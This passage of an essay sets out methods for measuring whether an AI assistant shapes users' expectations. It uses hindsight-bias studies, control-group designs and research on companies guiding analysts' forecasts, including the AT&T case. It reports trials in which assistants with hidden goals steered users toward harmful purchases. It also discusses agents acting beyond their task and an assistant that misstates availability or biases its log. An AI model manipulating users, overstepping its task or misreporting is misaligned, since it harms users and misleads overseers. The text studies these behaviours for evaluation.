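Arguments for and against an action are another candidate, but it matters who writes them. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one DeepSeek model wrote the arguments for and against another DeepSeek model's answers. A model that shares the assistant's blind spots may write a weak case against the action. People with opposing interests could each write one side instead, such as a finance department that wants the cheaper room and a colleague who has lost money on a non-refundable one.

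Evaluators can test the briefing the same way they test an explanation, no matter who writes it. They give it to some raters and not to others, on similar cases where the evaluators know the right answer. If the briefing makes raters more likely to accept both good and bad actions, it carries a framing of its own.

### When no right answer exists

On questions of taste, such as whether a quiet hotel is better than a central one, the evaluator can't sort actions into good and bad. If acceptance rises after an explanation, that alone can't show whether people learned something about their own preferences or just gave in.

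Questions of authorisation are easier because the evaluator can use the user's original request as a standard. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, made this distinction in an experiment where 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. The day's tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions, and the other seven went beyond those tasks.

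With this standard an evaluator can again measure two effects, but people sometimes welcome actions that go beyond their request. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Only 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. An evaluator who counted the phone call as a bad action would conclude that most of these people had poor judgement, when they may have been glad of the help.

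Another possible standard is what the user said they wanted before the agent started. Yan's participants first judged two sample actions in each of four categories, such as spending money. In the group that approved every action, later outcomes matched these preferences about 75% of the time. The approval prompts described each action without recommending it, so people departed from their stated preferences fairly often even without persuasion. An evaluator who uses earlier preferences therefore needs an unexposed group to measure how much people change their minds anyway.

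Rules that users set in advance worked less well as a standard. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", which does not specify whether a particular action is acceptable. When the agent then asked about actions that went beyond the task, these participants approved 133 of 199.

In matters of taste, an evaluator can check whether people come to prefer whatever the assistant argues for. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that a language model's arguments for and against an answer shifted people's ratings of how plausible it was, though not always in the intended direction. After reading an argument that dogs need "lots of attention", people rated that answer 0.4 points lower on average. In the hotel case, the assistant could give everyone the same facts but recommend the quiet hotel to a random half of users and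 the central one to the rest. If most people in both groups then prefer the hotel it recommended to them, the preference came from the assistant.

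## Asking people what they expected, before and after

The easiest way to measure surprise is to ask the user, after the assistant has acted, "Did you expect this?" The answer will usually understate the surprise because of hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

### Judging with the outcome in hand

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a paper from 1975, tested this on Israeli students. They read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly divided them into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence reporting one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of those four groups read something false. In one run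 of the experiment, with about 20 students per group, the average probabilities were:

| Outcome of the war | Students told no outcome | Students told this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the reported outcome got a higher average probability in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had looked improbable. Based on the group averages, a stalemate with a peace settlement carried 3.0 bits of surprise for students who didn't know the result and 1.9 bits for those who thought they did.

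Telling people to disregard the outcome barely helped. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely, not significantly less than the 10.8 points without that instruction. When 94 more students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered, the increase was 8.7 points. So after seeing the action, neither the user nor a rater can reliably report what the user expected beforehand.

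The outcome students read about also affected how they weighed the evidence. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read that the British won rated its importance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. So a user who explains convincingly why the booking was predictable may have come up with the explanation after seeing the booking.

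People's memories of what they expected are also unreliable. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on the trips. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

Estimates of the bias's size vary across replications. FORRT's catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on disregarding the outcome with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, from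 2024, also examined depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may share participants. Researchers have found the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases, so I wouldn't dismiss it. But its size evidently varies too much to correct late answers by a standard amount.

An evaluator can't fix hindsight bias just by warning people about it. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might. In a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, people who had seen a study's results found them less surprising than people who considered the same results hypothetically. Asking them how the study could have come out the other way reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

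Suppose that learning the outcome doubles the odds users say they would have given it. A user who would have given the non-refundable room a probability of 1/8 beforehand now says 2/9, and surprise falls from 3 bits to about 2.2. An evaluator who compared that answer with a baseline collected in advance would attribute about 0.8 bits of expectation-shaping to the assistant, even if it had said nothing.

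Asking everyone late doesn't cancel the error either. Exposed users who would have said 1/2 now say 2/3, or 0.6 bits. The difference between them and held-out raters is then 1.6 bits instead of 2, so the comparison misses some real expectation-shaping.

A user who sees an assistant book a non-refundable room learns something about that assistant and can reasonably expect similar choices next time. But surprise depends on what the user expected this time, and the only safe way to find that out is to ask before the assistant acts.

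### Two ratings and a control group

Several trials of manipulative AI have asked people for their views before and after a conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three hypothetical problems each. The problems were about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had four options, one good and three harmful. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription.

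Participants rated each option out of 10, discussed the problem with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three assistants, all built on GPT-4o:

- a neutral assistant, instructed to help the user without bias
- a manipulative assistant, with a hidden goal of steering the user towards one particular harmful option
- a manipulative assistant with the same goal and a list of tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt

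With the neutral assistant, 28.3% of purchase decisions shifted to a harmful option or from one harmful option to another. With the manipulative assistants, 61.4% did without the list of tactics and 59.6% with it. These figures are from the paper's results section and detailed tables; its abstract gives slightly different ones. For emotional problems, the corresponding figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The list of tactics made no significant difference, so a hidden goal was apparently enough to produce more harmful shifts.

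Most participants didn't notice the manipulation. Of those who discussed purchases with the manipulative assistant that had no list, 87% found it helpful, and only 13% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive when they described their impressions. Its developer would have learned very little about this from satisfaction ratings.

### Subtracting the control group's change

The ratings show why a before-and-after study needs a control group. Here are the averages for the neutral assistant and the manipulative assistant without the list of tactics:

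| Option rated | Neutral assistant | Manipulative assistant | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: harmful option being promoted | 5.53 to 5.74 (+0.21) | 5.54 to 7.04 (+1.50) | +1.29 |
| Purchases: best option | 6.22 to 7.22 (+1.00) | 6.41 to 5.81 (−0.60) | −1.60 |
| Emotional problems: harmful option being promoted | 6.11 to 5.82 (−0.29) | 5.75 to 7.19 (+1.44) | +1.73 |
| Emotional problems: best option | 7.22 to 8.25 (+1.03) | 6.88 to 6.71 (−0.17) | −1.20 |

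The last column is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the control group:

effect = (E₂ − E₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where E and C are the average ratings of the exposed and control groups, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. For the promoted purchase, this is (7.04 − 5.54) − (5.74 − 5.53) = 1.50 − 0.21 = 1.29.

In the bottom row, the manipulative assistant lowered people's rating of the best option by only 0.17 points. Without a control group, the researchers might have concluded that it barely affected people's opinion of good advice. But people who talked to the neutral assistant raised their rating of that option by 1.03 points. Compared with the neutral assistant, the manipulative one therefore lowered the rating by 1.20 points, mostly by preventing that increase.

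The subtraction is valid if the two groups would have changed by the same amount under the same treatment, and random assignment makes that assumption reasonable. It removes the effects of thinking about the problem for longer, getting used to the scale and feeling tired by the third scenario.

It also removes regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories, and analysed only people who first rated their belief at 50 or more out of 100. Someone whose rating wavers between 40 and 60 is included only if their first rating falls in the upper half of that range, and will probably give a lower rating the next time even if nobody argues with them. In one of their two experiments, the researchers therefore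 had a control group chat with an AI about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs, and then rate the conspiracy theory again.

The control group's task determines what the subtraction measures. Costello and colleagues compared a persuasive conversation with an irrelevant one, so the difference they measured includes everything people learned from the AI's facts. Sabour and colleagues compared a manipulative assistant with a helpful one, so their control group was more like raters given a neutral briefing. But both assistants used the same model, and the researchers suspect that its biases explain some of the harmful shifts in the control group.

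*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. The control group instead read cards that were also selected to favour one side. Subtracting that group's change removes the effect of a one-sided selection of facts and leaves what the conversation added. This control would understate expectation-shaping, because an assistant's selection of facts is part of its framing.

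Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics in the model's messages and found that the count didn't consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. Reading the transcripts therefore can't replace studying participants.

### Recognising manipulation without fighting it

People who know that an assistant is manipulating them might correct for it, and their later answers might then be as good as a held-out rater's. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that tells users about the manipulation. 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, and the chatbot covertly steered them towards a harmful belief about it. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, these users saw labels on replies that used emotional, cognitive or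 social pressure, and could click to see the tactic and the hidden motive.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3. So the disclosures protected people's beliefs. They also reduced trust in the chatbot's intentions, from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7.

Users with the interface offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Their trust in its intentions fell by 0.84 standard deviations, but their willingness to act on its advice fell by only about half a standard deviation. Users who confronted the chatbot more often were not reliably less swayed by it. Those who argued with its advice were somewhat less swayed, but they may have been harder to persuade to begin with.

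An evaluator who asks "Did you feel manipulated?" will learn little about whether the user's expectations or decisions changed, because a user may notice the manipulation and still go along with it, or reject the advice without noticing the manipulation.

The headline figure of 78% less movement is uncertain because everyone in the study talked to the manipulative chatbot, so we can't tell how far beliefs would have drifted without it. Some upward drift is likely, because the software offered participants the topics they had rated lowest for belief and confidence, and low ratings tend to rise the second time. If 3 points of each group's movement were drift, the disclosures would have prevented 12.0 of the remaining 12.3 points, or 98%. The 12-point difference between the groups is more reliable, since drift should affect both equally. However, people who have just seen a chatbot labelled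 manipulative may be reluctant to admit that it persuaded them.

### Asking about the assistant's own conduct

These trials measured participants' choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and their preferences and beliefs about a topic. None measured surprise, and nobody asked participants what they expected the assistant itself to do. The trials show that conversation can change people's judgements without their noticing, but not that an assistant can make its own actions seem more predictable, which would need a separate test.

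The same design would work for that test. Before the assistant says anything, each user assigns a credence to each action on the list. The assistant then sends its message to a random half of the users, while the others read something unrelated. Everyone assigns credences again before the assistant acts. Suppose the average surprise of the non-refundable booking falls from 3 bits to 1 among exposed users, and from 3 to 2.7 in the control group because its members have had time to remember that company travel budgets are tight. The expectation part is then 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 bits. To separate information from framing, the evaluator would give a third group the neutral briefing.

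Kocielnik and colleagues came close to this when they asked users of the scheduling assistant about its accuracy before and after use, but they didn't ask what users expected it to do.

### What the early question can do

Asking beforehand avoids hindsight bias, but the question can affect people. A user who has never thought about cancellation terms may start to when a form lists "non-refundable room" as a possibility. That can change the baseline and also make the user read the assistant's message more critically.

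Costello and colleagues tested whether the order of their questions affected their results. In the usual version of their experiment, people described a conspiracy theory, explained their evidence for it, and then rated their belief. Explaining a belief can expose gaps in it, so this order might have changed the first rating. When one group rated their belief before explaining it, the AI's effect held up. That is reassuring about the order of the questions, but it doesn't show whether giving a rating before the conversation affected the results, because even this group gave one.

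People who have just typed "12%" may also type it again to seem consistent or because they remember it. This makes the effect of framing look weaker than it is. A longer gap between the two questions helps people forget their first answer, but it also gives them more time to learn about hotel prices from other sources.

An early question can also reveal the purpose of the study. A participant who rates a non-refundable booking, reads a message praising non-refundable bookings and then rates the booking again can easily guess what the researchers are testing. Some participants will then give the answer they think the researchers want, and others will resist changing their rating. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), on which Smith and colleagues based their study, began with distractor questions to reduce such effects. Smith and colleagues had people rate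 eight statements, although each conversation concerned only one of them. In the hotel case, an evaluator could also ask about flights, taxis and restaurant bookings.

If an early question makes users suspicious, the harm to the measurement may depend on how the assistant persuades. When Costello and colleagues told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, it remained about as persuasive. The only change that substantially weakened it was telling it to persuade without facts and arguments. Knowing that someone wants to persuade you doesn't make their evidence worse. Disclosure made a large difference in the study by Smith and colleagues, where the chatbot relied on pressure and concealed its goal. Suspicion is therefore likely to mask the effects of framing, which the evaluator wants to find, more than the effects of information.

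An evaluator may also want to know whether people who trust AI are easier to influence. Asking about trust before the message may put people on their guard, and asking afterwards may measure trust that the message created. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) compares asking before, asking after and randomising the order. It proves that none of the three can establish even the direction of such a difference without further assumptions, for instance about how strongly an early question can influence later answers.

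### The Solomon four-group design

Researchers can measure the effect of the early question by leaving it out for some people. The Solomon four-group design does this by combining two random choices: whether a person answers the question beforehand, and whether they receive the treatment. *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* used it to evaluate lessons for nursing students, with ordinary lessons about stress for the control groups. Everyone answers the question at the end. For the hotel booking, the final results might look like this, with invented figures for the average surprise in bits:

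| | Asked beforehand | Not asked beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's message | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated message | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Effect of the assistant's message | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The bottom row of the table shows that the message lowered surprise by 1.3 bits among people who answered the question beforehand and by 2.0 bits among those who didn't. Asking early hid about a third of the effect, perhaps because people stuck to their first answers. Without the message, the question made little difference (2.9 bits against 3.0), so an evaluator who tested the question only on the control groups would have judged it harmless.

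Statisticians call the 0.7-bit discrepancy an interaction. *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults* describes the usual procedure of testing for an interaction first and combining the evidence from all four groups if none is significant. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* applied the test to persuasion. It examined messages about whether scientists agree that cannabis relieves chronic pain, and compared people who had answered questions beforehand with people who had not.

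The weakness of this procedure is that interactions are hard to detect. With four equal groups, the interaction has twice the standard error of the message's average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes four times as many people. In the example, the average effect is 1.65 bits and the interaction is only 0.7, so detecting the interaction would take about 22 times as many people as detecting the average effect. A study big enough to detect the framing could easily miss the distortion, and the researchers would then combine groups they should have kept separate.

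All the trials by Sabour, Akbulut, Smith and their colleagues asked every participant for ratings beforehand, so we don't know whether giving those ratings made participants more or less resistant to manipulation than ordinary users.

If an evaluator can't run four groups, I would drop the early question rather than the control group. With random assignment, comparing final answers alone gives an unbiased estimate. The early rating mainly adds precision, but if ratings vary equally at both times, subtracting it from the final rating reduces noise only when the two correlate above 0.5. Using the early rating as a predictor in a regression avoids this drawback, and Smith and colleagues did so as a check on their main result.

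The early question is still worth asking when the evaluator wants to know how the message affected a particular user, or to find users whose expectations it shifted in opposite directions.

### When "acceptable" changes its meaning

A person's second rating can differ from their first even if their opinion of the action hasn't changed, because they now use the scale differently. Health researchers call this response shift. A patient who adapts to a chronic illness may rate their health higher than they did a year ago, even with the same symptoms, because "good" now means something more modest to them. Similarly, a user may start to call small unauthorised charges "acceptable" after an assistant tells them about travellers who lost thousands on bad bookings.

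A control group doesn't solve this. If the assistant's message caused the shift, only the exposed users experience it, so subtracting the control group's change doesn't remove it. Credences are less vulnerable than approval ratings, because a probability of 1/8 means the same before and after the message, whereas "fairly acceptable" may not.

Anchoring vignettes can help. These are short descriptions of invented cases that people rate on the same scale as the case of interest. The vignettes stay the same, so if their ratings move, the person's standards have probably moved. Suppose a user rates three vignettes and the actual booking for acceptability, from 1 to 7, before and after reading the assistant's message:

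| Case | Before | After, if standards moved | After, if opinion of the booking moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette: an assistant shares a passport number without asking | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Vignette: an assistant buys a $15 seat reservation without asking | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Vignette: an assistant asks before every payment | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| The non-refundable booking | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The booking's score rises by two points either way. If the user has become more lenient in general, the booking still ranks level with the seat reservation. If only the user's opinion of the booking has changed, it now ranks above the seat reservation. The evaluator can record where the booking ranks among the vignettes and compare those rankings instead of the raw scores.

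The method assumes that people apply the same standard to the vignettes as to their own case, and that they understand the vignettes the same way each time. An assistant can easily break the second assumption by arguing that experienced travellers don't fuss over small charges. The user may sincerely change their mind about the seat reservation, and the evaluator will mistake the new opinion for a new use of the scale. Vignettes about unrelated tasks, such as deleting old files, are safer in this respect, but an evaluator using them won't detect that a user has become more lenient only about travel.

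Correcting for a shift in standards may hide a real harm. An assistant that makes users more tolerant of unauthorised spending in general has arguably done more harm than one that talks them into a single booking. Evaluators should therefore report both the raw change and the change relative to the vignettes.

Researchers studying response shift also ask people afterwards to rate their earlier situation again by their present standards. Here that would mean asking users how acceptable they would have found the booking before the message, and Fischhoff's students show how badly people answer such questions. With vignettes, users rate a case that is in front of them, so they don't have to remember or reconstruct an earlier state of mind.

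## Companies that guide analysts' forecasts downwards

Each quarter, stock analysts forecast how much a listed company will earn per share. They publish and date these forecasts before the company reports its earnings, so hindsight can't distort the record. Investors then compare the reported earnings with the analysts' average forecast, known as the consensus. The difference is called the earnings surprise, and if a company falls short, its share price is likely to drop.

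Managers who expect earnings to fall short of analysts' forecasts can raise earnings, either by selling more or by using the discretion that accounting rules allow. They can also lower the forecasts by giving analysts earnings guidance, meaning hints or figures about the coming results. Guidance used this way is expectation-shaping, because it changes the forecast rather than the action. Accounting researchers have tried for more than twenty years to distinguish the two. This is difficult because all the analysts who follow a company hear from it, so there are no held-out raters to ask.

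### Modelling the forecast without guidance

In 2002, the accounting researcher Dawn Matsumoto used a statistical model in place of the missing raters. It estimates what analysts would have forecast without guidance, in four steps:

1. Take the companies in one industry and estimate, from the previous year's data, how the change in a quarter's earnings depends on the change in the quarter before and on the return on the company's shares. Each change is the difference from the same quarter a year earlier, because many businesses are seasonal.
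2. Put one company's latest figures into that formula to predict the change in its earnings this quarter.
3. Add the predicted change to what the company earned in the same quarter last year. The sum is the modelled forecast.
4. Compare it with the analysts' last forecast before the company reports. If the analysts are lower, flag the quarter as one with downward guidance.

As a formula, the modelled forecast is

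M = L + a + bD + cR,

where L is last year's earnings for the quarter, D is the previous quarter's change and R is the return on the shares compared with the market. The model estimates a, b and c. Matsumoto also divided earnings by the share price to make companies comparable, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in cents.

Suppose a company earned $1.00 in the same quarter last year. Its earnings rose by 14 cents in the previous quarter, and its shares have beaten the market by 10 percentage points. If a is 1 cent, b is 0.5 and c is 0.2 cents per percentage point, the predicted rise is 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 cents, and the modelled forecast is $1.10. The analysts' final forecast is $1.02, and the company reports $1.03.

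| Compared with | Forecast | Reported | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' final forecast | $1.02 | $1.03 | +1 cent |
| Modelled forecast | $1.10 | $1.03 | −7 cents |

Investors see a company that beat expectations by a cent. The estimated expectation part is the difference between the two surprises, 8 cents. This equals the modelled forecast minus the analysts' forecast, since the reported figure cancels out.

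Matsumoto applied the method to US companies' results from the mid-1990s. Companies were more likely to avoid falling short of analysts' forecasts if their large investors traded often, or if they depended heavily on the trust of customers, suppliers and staff. Matsumoto then looked at the quarters in which companies met analysts' forecasts, and tested whether companies with these incentives more often had unusually favourable accounting adjustments, or analysts' forecasts below the modelled one. The results suggested that companies used accounting adjustments and also guided analysts' forecasts downwards.

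Comparing companies with stronger and weaker incentives was important because the share of flagged quarters means little by itself. Even if no company guided analysts and the model was right on average, about half of all forecasts would fall below the modelled one by chance.

### Forecasts that start high and end low

An analyst's own earlier forecast can also serve as the baseline. In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) tracked forecasts from 1984 to 2001 as earnings announcements approached. In every period they studied, the median forecast started above actual earnings and then fell. It ended up below actual earnings, by about one cent, only from 1992 onwards.

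The timing fits a change in executives' incentives. Companies were paying managers more in stock options, and in 1991 US regulators effectively let managers sell the shares as soon as they exercised an option. Many companies also barred insiders from trading in the weeks before results, so sales bunched just afterwards, when disappointing results would have cost the seller most.

Richardson and his co-authors therefore divided 53,653 company-quarters according to whether directors and officers sold more shares than they bought in the 20 trading days after the announcement.

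| | Insiders were net sellers | Insiders were not |
|---|---|---|
| Company met or beat the final forecast | 66% | 54% |
| Company met or beat the final forecast after the first one had been too high | 27% | 21% |

Insiders may sell because the company had unexpectedly good news, which would be an innocent explanation for the top row. Richardson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and added the bottom row to address it, since good news alone doesn't explain why forecasts would start too high and then drop below the result. That helps, but a company with real trouble early in the quarter and a small recovery at the end would produce the same pattern. The companies whose insiders sold were also larger, faster-growing and more often profitable. In a regression that controlled for these and other differences, the odds of a beatable forecast were still about 1.4 times as high when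 insiders sold.

Even among the sellers' companies, nearly three quarters of the forecasts that started too high were still too high at the end. Most companies in that position either didn't guide analysts or didn't guide them far enough.

Bradshaw, Lee and Peterson proposed another cause in 2016, the difficulty of forecasting some companies' earnings. Analysts who start out too optimistic will lower their forecasts as they learn more, whether or not anyone guides them. But learning should bring forecasts closer to actual earnings, and it doesn't obviously explain why they would fall below them. The last cent of the decline, which takes forecasts below actual earnings, is therefore better evidence of guidance than the long decline before it.

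### Real bad news that the model missed

Suppose the company in the example never spoke to an analyst. A fire closed one of its warehouses, newspapers reported it, and analysts worked out that the closure would cost 8 cents a share. They cut their forecasts to $1.02. The model has no data on the fire, so it still predicts $1.10 and attributes the 8-cent difference to guidance.

The main weakness of the method is that anything the model fails to predict ends up in the residual, the gap between its forecast and the real one, which the researcher then interprets as influence. Matsumoto included share returns partly to reduce this problem, since bad news tends to lower the share price and therefore the modelled forecast. But a share price reflects many years of expected profits, so a fire that reduces one quarter's earnings by 8 cents may hardly move it.

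Share returns can also cause the opposite error. If the company gives its guidance in public and the shares fall, the modelled forecast falls too. The baseline then includes part of the framing it was supposed to exclude, so the estimate leaves out some of the guidance.

Averaging over many companies removes only some of the error. If the model's predictions are typically off by 10 cents in either direction, a shortfall of 8 cents or more will occur by chance about one time in five, so the example proves nothing about that company. Across 400 unrelated companies, the average would typically be off by only about half a cent. In a recession, however, the model may be too optimistic about all 400, and a larger sample won't reduce that error.

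Guidance can also be honest. Ajinkya and Gift reported in 1984 that managers issue forecasts to correct the market's expectations, and a manager who knows about the fire before the analysts do has good reason to tell them. In that case the residual still measures the company's influence, but the company influenced the analysts by informing them.

Researchers still use residuals in this way. Shuto (2024) used companies' finances to predict Japanese managers' first earnings forecasts and treated the unexplained part as forecast management. Companies with unusually high forecasts had poor share returns over the following year. This suggests that the residual contains some exaggeration, though it would also contain some honest optimism that turned out to be wrong.

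### The same forecast for two audiences

Japanese data offer a way to avoid the model. Japan's stock exchanges require companies to publish forecasts of sales and profits, and a government survey collects forecasts of the same figures at about the same time. The survey answers are confidential, and the law forbids government agencies from using them against a company. Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan (2020) obtained both sets of forecasts for *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?*

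Subtracting the confidential forecast from the public one removes the effect of what the company knows, such as news of a warehouse fire, because that would lower both forecasts. The difference mainly reflects the audience. The public forecasts were lower than the confidential ones for both sales and profits. The gap was wider at companies where bonuses made up more of executives' pay, and it predicted larger positive surprises later, so analysts evidently didn't adjust for it.

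Both sets of forecasts were too optimistic on average, but managers had shaded the public ones downwards. This happened to offset some of their overconfidence and brought the public forecasts closer to the results. A researcher who checked only the accuracy of those forecasts would therefore have seen nothing suspicious.

The gap also reversed when companies named financing as their most pressing problem. Their public forecasts became more optimistic than their confidential ones, presumably because they might soon need to sell shares at a good price. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) consider both companies that guide forecasts down and companies that guide them up in order to miss them. A test that flags only low forecasts would overlook forecasts that are too high.

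An evaluator could use the same design by comparing what an assistant tells the user with what it records for someone else. If it tells the user that refundable rooms are nearly gone while its search log lists fourteen, the evaluator can spot the mismatch without a model of the user. However, the Japanese comparison depends on managers having no reason to bias the confidential forecast, and an assistant would have a reason to bias its log if its developers also rewarded it for keeping the log tidy.

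### Twenty phone calls from AT&T

Researchers rarely learn what a company told each analyst. An exception is *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2021), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, accused the telephone company AT&T of guiding analysts in private.

According to the complaint, AT&T learned in March 2016 that customers were replacing their smartphones at a record-low rate and that its revenue would fall more than $1 billion short of the consensus. Its head of investor relations told three executives to phone analysts one by one and "walk the analysts down". They called about 20 firms over the next six weeks, and every firm lowered its forecast.

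The complaint lists revenue forecasts from before and after the calls for 19 of the firms. Their average fell from $41.411 billion to $40.418 billion, and AT&T then reported $40.535 billion, which was $876 million below the earlier average and $117 million above the later one. The expectation part is the difference between the two averages, $993 million.

Most of the drop in forecasts reflected accurate information. The average error of the 19 forecasts, ignoring direction, fell from $876 million to about $270 million, because the smartphone market had weakened. A neutral briefing on AT&T's final results would have lowered the average forecast by the same $876 million. The remaining $117 million of the drop took the average below the actual result, but even that may not have been deliberate, since AT&T's own estimate in mid-March was lower still, at $39.6 billion.

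The later calls are harder to excuse. By 8 April, the executives knew that revenue from selling phones and other equipment had fallen by only 6.5% from the year before. Six of the firms they called after that date then forecast falls of 14.5% to 24%. The SEC alleges that in two of these calls an executive passed on the record-low upgrade rate of 5%. The analysts evidently didn't learn that equipment revenue had held up better than this rate suggested. Like the robot's report that mentioned only the blocked corridor, the upgrade rate was accurate but gave its audience a false picture.

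The complaint also alleges that one executive lied to an analyst, saying the consensus was for an upgrade rate of about 5% and an 18% fall in equipment revenue. These were AT&T's internal projections. The real consensus was for an upgrade rate of 6.4% and a 1.7% rise in equipment revenue. The false figures made the analyst's revenue forecast more accurate, so, as with the rescuer's blocked door, an evaluator would have had to ask about the consensus itself to detect the lie.

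In *Opinion & Order*, Judge Engelmayer (2022) called the evidence that AT&T had disclosed important non-public information "formidable", but left it to a jury to decide whether the executives knew or recklessly ignored what they were doing. No jury decided this, and that December the SEC (2022) announced that AT&T had agreed to pay $6.25 million, the largest penalty in a case of this kind, without admitting or denying the allegations.

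### After the fair-disclosure rule

AT&T's calls fell under Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the SEC introduced in 2000. The rule requires a company that deliberately gives important non-public information to analysts or investors to publish it at the same time. A company may still talk forecasts down as long as it does so in public. The SEC has not often enforced the rule. According to Engelmayer, only one reported case before AT&T's had led to a contested lawsuit, and the court dismissed it.

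Expectations management declined after Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect, but it is unclear how much of the decline the rule caused. *Has Regulation Changed the Market's Reward for Meeting Or Beating Expectations?* (Williams, DaDalt and colleagues, 2006) found the decline in a study of 4,152 announcements by companies that habitually met or beat forecasts. *The effect of Regulation Fair Disclosure on expectations management* (Canace, Caylor and colleagues, 2010) used a control group of foreign companies that trade in the United States and are exempt from the rule, and found that expectations management declined among them too. Either something else caused much of the decline, or the exempt companies chose to behave as though the rule applied to them.

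Any decline may also have been temporary. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress tightened the law on financial reporting in 2002. *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* (Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2007) compared the years before the scandals with 2003 to mid-2006. It found that managers afterwards relied less on favourable accounting adjustments to meet forecasts and more on downward guidance. This would be expected if the law made it riskier to manipulate results but not expectations. However, the paper also cites Bartov and Cohen, who found that both practices had declined, so it isn't certain that managers replaced one with the other.

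Investors seem to have noticed the practice. In the same study, the extra share return for meeting a forecast or beating it by up to a cent disappeared after the scandals, and the extra return for beating it by more than that shrank.

Companies that gave up quarterly guidance altogether are a poor baseline for what analysts expect without guidance, because they were evidently in worse shape than companies that continued. Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal examined 96 companies that publicly stopped guiding between October 2000 and January 2006. The companies' shares had been doing badly beforehand and fell by another 4.8% on average around the announcement. Comparing them with companies that kept guiding would therefore confuse the effect of silence with the effect of poor prospects.

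The AT&T calls and the Japanese forecasts show that the practice hasn't died out. It's much harder to say how common private guidance is now, since telephone calls seldom leave a public record.

### When the result follows the forecast

The worked example assumed that the company would have reported $1.03 whatever analysts expected. Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, gives reason to doubt this. When two brokerages merge, some analysts stop covering a company, and the average forecast changes for reasons unrelated to its business. Using these changes, Shore found that reported earnings move one for one with the forecast, mainly through accounting adjustments.

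If that held exactly in the example, a forecast of $1.10 would have led the company to report about $1.11. The visible surprise would then have been one cent with or without guidance. Guidance would have spared the company 8 cents of accounting adjustments, and Shore finds that investors regard such adjustments as costly.

The 8 cents still measures how far the analysts' final forecast was below the modelled one. But the company wouldn't necessarily have disappointed investors by 7 cents if it had kept quiet. Likewise, the assistant in the hotel example might have booked a refundable room if the user had still been expecting one.

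### From analysts to users

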